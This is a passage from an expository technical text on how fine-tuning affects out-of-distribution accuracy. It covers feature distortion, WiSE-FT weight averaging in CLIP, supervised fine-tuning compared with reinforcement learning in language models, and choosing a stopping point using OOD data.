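On larger shifts, full fine-tuning can lower OOD accuracy itself. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the last layer, and with LP-FT, which trains the last layer first and then the whole network. The table shows averages over six ID and ten OOD datasets, using image networks of the time, including CLIP.

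| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The first two rows show a trade-off, and the third improves on both. Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD datasets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet v2, the two close replications.

In a small example of the mechanism, the target is y = x₁ + x₂. A pretrained layer computes one feature, h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and starts with the ideal weights b₁ = b₂ = 1. The last layer multiplies h by v, so the ideal v is also 1. The input x₂ is always 0 in the ID data but varies in the OOD data.

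Linear probing changes only v. It finds v = 1, which is right everywhere. Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until v·b₁ = 1, which fits the ID data. It never changes b₂, because x₂ is 0 in every training example. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value, so the result depends on where v starts:

| Starting v | Final v | Final b₁ | Prediction for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | Prediction for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
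|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |

The correct prediction is 1 in both cases. Fine-tuning has adjusted the part of the feature that the ID data use and left the other part unchanged, so one value of v no longer suits both. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. In the middle row, v already has the value linear probing would find, so fine-tuning has nothing to correct. This is the reason for training the last layer first.

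Stopping early would not help here. In the first row, v climbs steadily from 0 to 0.79, so the prediction for x₂ is best at the end. Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version for linear networks with good pretrained features, in which the OOD error stays above a positive bound throughout fine-tuning. In their experiments, choosing the stopping point and learning rate by OOD accuracy raised full fine-tuning only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing tuned the same way.

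The advantage of linear probing depends on good pretrained features. Fine-tuning can do better when the features are poorer, as Yu and Zhang's group found for sketches. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods across six training domains and found that linear probing had the lowest OOD robustness (61%) and full fine-tuning the highest (73%). The result from Kumar's group, which favoured frozen features, therefore does not hold in general.

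### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a way to keep much of what fine-tuning removes. Their method, WiSE-FT, needs a model that can already do the task before fine-tuning. CLIP can, because it can compare an image with a caption for each class, which researchers call zero-shot classification. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the new model uses

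(1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

with α between 0 and 1. The next table shows their results for a large CLIP model. The effective robustness on ImageNet v2 follows from the line fitted by Andreassen's group, and the last column is an average over ImageNet v2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older network misclassified.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet v2 | Effective robustness on v2 (points) | Five shifted sets |
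|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot (α = 0) | 76.6% | 70.5% | +5.8 | 73.4% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 75.8% | +0.3 | 72.6% |
| Whole model fine-tuned (α = 1) | 86.2% | 76.8% | −0.1 | 68.6% |
| Half and half (α = 0.5) | 86.8% | 79.5% | +1.8 | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning the whole model raised accuracy on ImageNet v2 by 6.3 points but lowered it on ImageNet-R from 89.0% to 79.8% and on ImageNet-A from 77.7% to 65.4%. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning therefore shows positive transfer on ImageNet v2, where the shift is mild, and a trade-off on the other two datasets. Here "ID" means the fine-tuning data, not the pretraining data.

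As α increases from 0 (the original weights) to 1 (the fully fine-tuned weights), the model traces a curve on the plot of ID against OOD accuracy. Both accuracies rise at first, but average OOD accuracy peaks at 77.4% and then falls to 68.6%, while ImageNet (ID) accuracy peaks at 87.1% and ends slightly lower. Near α = 1, reducing α therefore improves both.

Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models works, which is surprising because averaging two unrelated networks usually gives one no better than chance. These two share a starting point, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the models' scores for each class. Suppose that, for a sketch, the original model scores the right class 3 points above a wrong one, and the fine-tuned model scores it 1 point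 below. The average then puts the right class ahead by 1 point. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet.

Their experiments also show that ID accuracy reveals little about the fine-tuning settings. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but differed by up to 8 points under shift, which would look like a vertical line on a plot of OOD against ID accuracy. Over a wider range, raising the learning rate increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and lowered accuracy under shift by 8, which gives a falling line.

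These results are for models from 2021 and 2022, but the problem persists. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) still describes ordinary fine-tuning as raising ID accuracy while greatly lowering OOD accuracy, and describes the methods developed since as leaving room for improvement. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies WiSE-FT to language models, mainly to keep their answers varied. Reinforcement learning starting from the averaged model reached higher accuracy with less data.

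### Language models: imitation and reward

Developers usually adapt a pretrained language model in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) lets it write its own answers and rewards the good ones. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts text and images.

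In the card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, and in the OOD test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, the training answers were compass directions and the OOD answers were relative ones, such as "left". The prompt always stated the rule. The table shows OOD success rates for the card game and the share of correct steps for navigation.

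| Task | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The rule never changed in training, so a model that read the rule and one that had memorised it could do equally well on the ID data. The task is underspecified in that respect, and the two training methods favoured different solutions. The drop to 1.3% may have happened because the model kept answering with compass directions. Poor spatial reasoning is probably not the cause, since guessing among a few relative directions would do much better.

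*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives this kind of explanation for a similar result. The study trained models on one task about predicting their own behaviour and tested them on others. On the combined tests, all three recipes that included SFT scored below the untrained model, and all three RL-only recipes scored above it. The paper attributes the failure to SFT narrowing the model's output to the format of its training answers.

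RL after SFT can recover some of the lost OOD accuracy. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) used a variant of the same card game in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*. RL raised OOD accuracy from 9.0% to 15.4% for a Llama model and from 17.1% to 19.7% for a Qwen model, but could not restore it after severe overfitting.

*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (Fesser, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the most informative design for reading these patterns. It covers more than 100 models trained on questions about DNA, RNA and proteins, mostly using Qwen language models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The OOD questions concerned molecular pathways, a disease and species that were absent from training. With more epochs of SFT, ID accuracy kept rising well after OOD accuracy had peaked. In the RNA task, OOD accuracy fell about 18 points from its peak. RL from a good SFT model usually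 raised both accuracies. Across all checkpoints, RL models generally had higher OOD accuracy than SFT models with similar ID accuracy.

More protein examples, each seen only once, raised both scores. This is consistent with the argument about biased data, because new examples from the same source can reduce the memorisation that repeating old examples encourages, even though they leave the bias in place.

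In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 language models on 128 sentence pairs from MNLI or the similar SNLI dataset, then tested them on seven other datasets. In robotics, *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) closely reproduced an earlier comparison of SFT and RL for models that turn images and instructions into actions. The table compares some of these results.

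| What changes | ID score | OOD score | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| More SFT epochs, DNA, 1.7-billion model | 68% after 1 epoch, 90% after 16 | Peak of 73% at 2–4 epochs, 68% after 32 | Falling after the peak |
| 4,000 → 20,000 protein examples, same model | 0.17 → 0.23 | 0.11 → 0.22 | Rising |
| SFT → RL, robot control | 78% → 94% | 55% → 75% | Rising |
| OPT, smallest → largest, SNLI → MNLI | 94.2% → 96.1% | 78.6% → 86.0% | Rising |
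| The same OPT models, SNLI → PAWS | 94.2% → 96.1% | 50.6% → 49.7% | Flat, at chance |

PAWS contains sentence pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings. The flat line in the last row, which looks like no transfer, depends on the OPT models as well as on the pair of datasets. The largest OLMo2 model reached 69.6% on PAWS after the same fine-tuning.

Other work also finds that the effect of SFT on OOD accuracy depends on the model and data. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT on mathematics improved OOD results for a Llama model and worsened the average OOD accuracy of two Qwen models. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that some of the evidence against SFT comes from models trained only briefly, or trained on example answers without long written reasoning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering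 the SFT data to close the gap with RL.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves a related result in a simplified model. SFT makes almost no errors on OOD problems if each solution method they need has a probability of at least 1/log K in the training data, where K sets the size of the problem. Its accuracy is at most one half if they need methods with a probability of at most 1/K. For K = 1,000, these thresholds are about 14% and 0.1%. So SFT can transfer well when its examples cover the methods that the new problems require.

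The studies disagree about whether SFT should come before RL. For the biological models, one to three epochs of SFT followed by five to seven of RL gave the best OOD accuracy, and RL alone did worse. In the self-modeling study, RL alone did better than SFT followed by RL. According to *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), RL without good demonstrations often stalls on harder tasks, because the model rarely produces an answer worth rewarding. The biological models also had to learn to read an unfamiliar kind of input, so examples probably helped them more.

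Few of these studies vary models widely enough to establish a pattern. Many compare two training methods on one or two base models, which gives too few points to test for a trend. Fesser and colleagues come closest, but many of their points are different training lengths of the same small models, and their RNA test covers one new disease. There is good evidence that long SFT can produce a falling trend within a run and that RL often raises both accuracies. But these experiments don't show how common each pattern is among language models, and none includes the strongest current models.

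### When to stop training

A developer needs OOD data to decide when to stop fine-tuning, because ID accuracy can keep rising whether or not OOD accuracy does. In the experiments by Andreassen's group, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy until the end of fine-tuning, so stopping at the peak of effective robustness would have given a worse model on both datasets. In the DNA task, OOD accuracy peaked between epochs 2 and 4, while ID accuracy was still rising.

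The developer can save the model after every epoch and compare the saved versions on the same labelled OOD examples. Suppose accuracy drops from 73% to 68% between two epochs because the later version corrects the earlier version's mistakes on 5% of the examples but gets 10% wrong that the earlier version got right. About 230 examples are enough for that drop to be statistically significant at the 95% level.

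The examples should come from the same source as the data the developer will use the model on. Boglioni and colleagues took OOD accuracies recorded during fine-tuning, subtracted the part that ID accuracy predicts, and correlated the remainders between pairs of OOD test sets. Some correlations were positive and others negative, and the sign for a given pair could change from one model to another. The best point to stop fine-tuning for one OOD dataset may therefore be a poor one for another.

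Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights equally (α = 0.5) is a reasonable default for models like CLIP when there are no OOD labels. In experiments by Wortsman's group, it came within half a percentage point of the best average OOD accuracy. But they could recommend it only because they had tested it on labelled OOD data.
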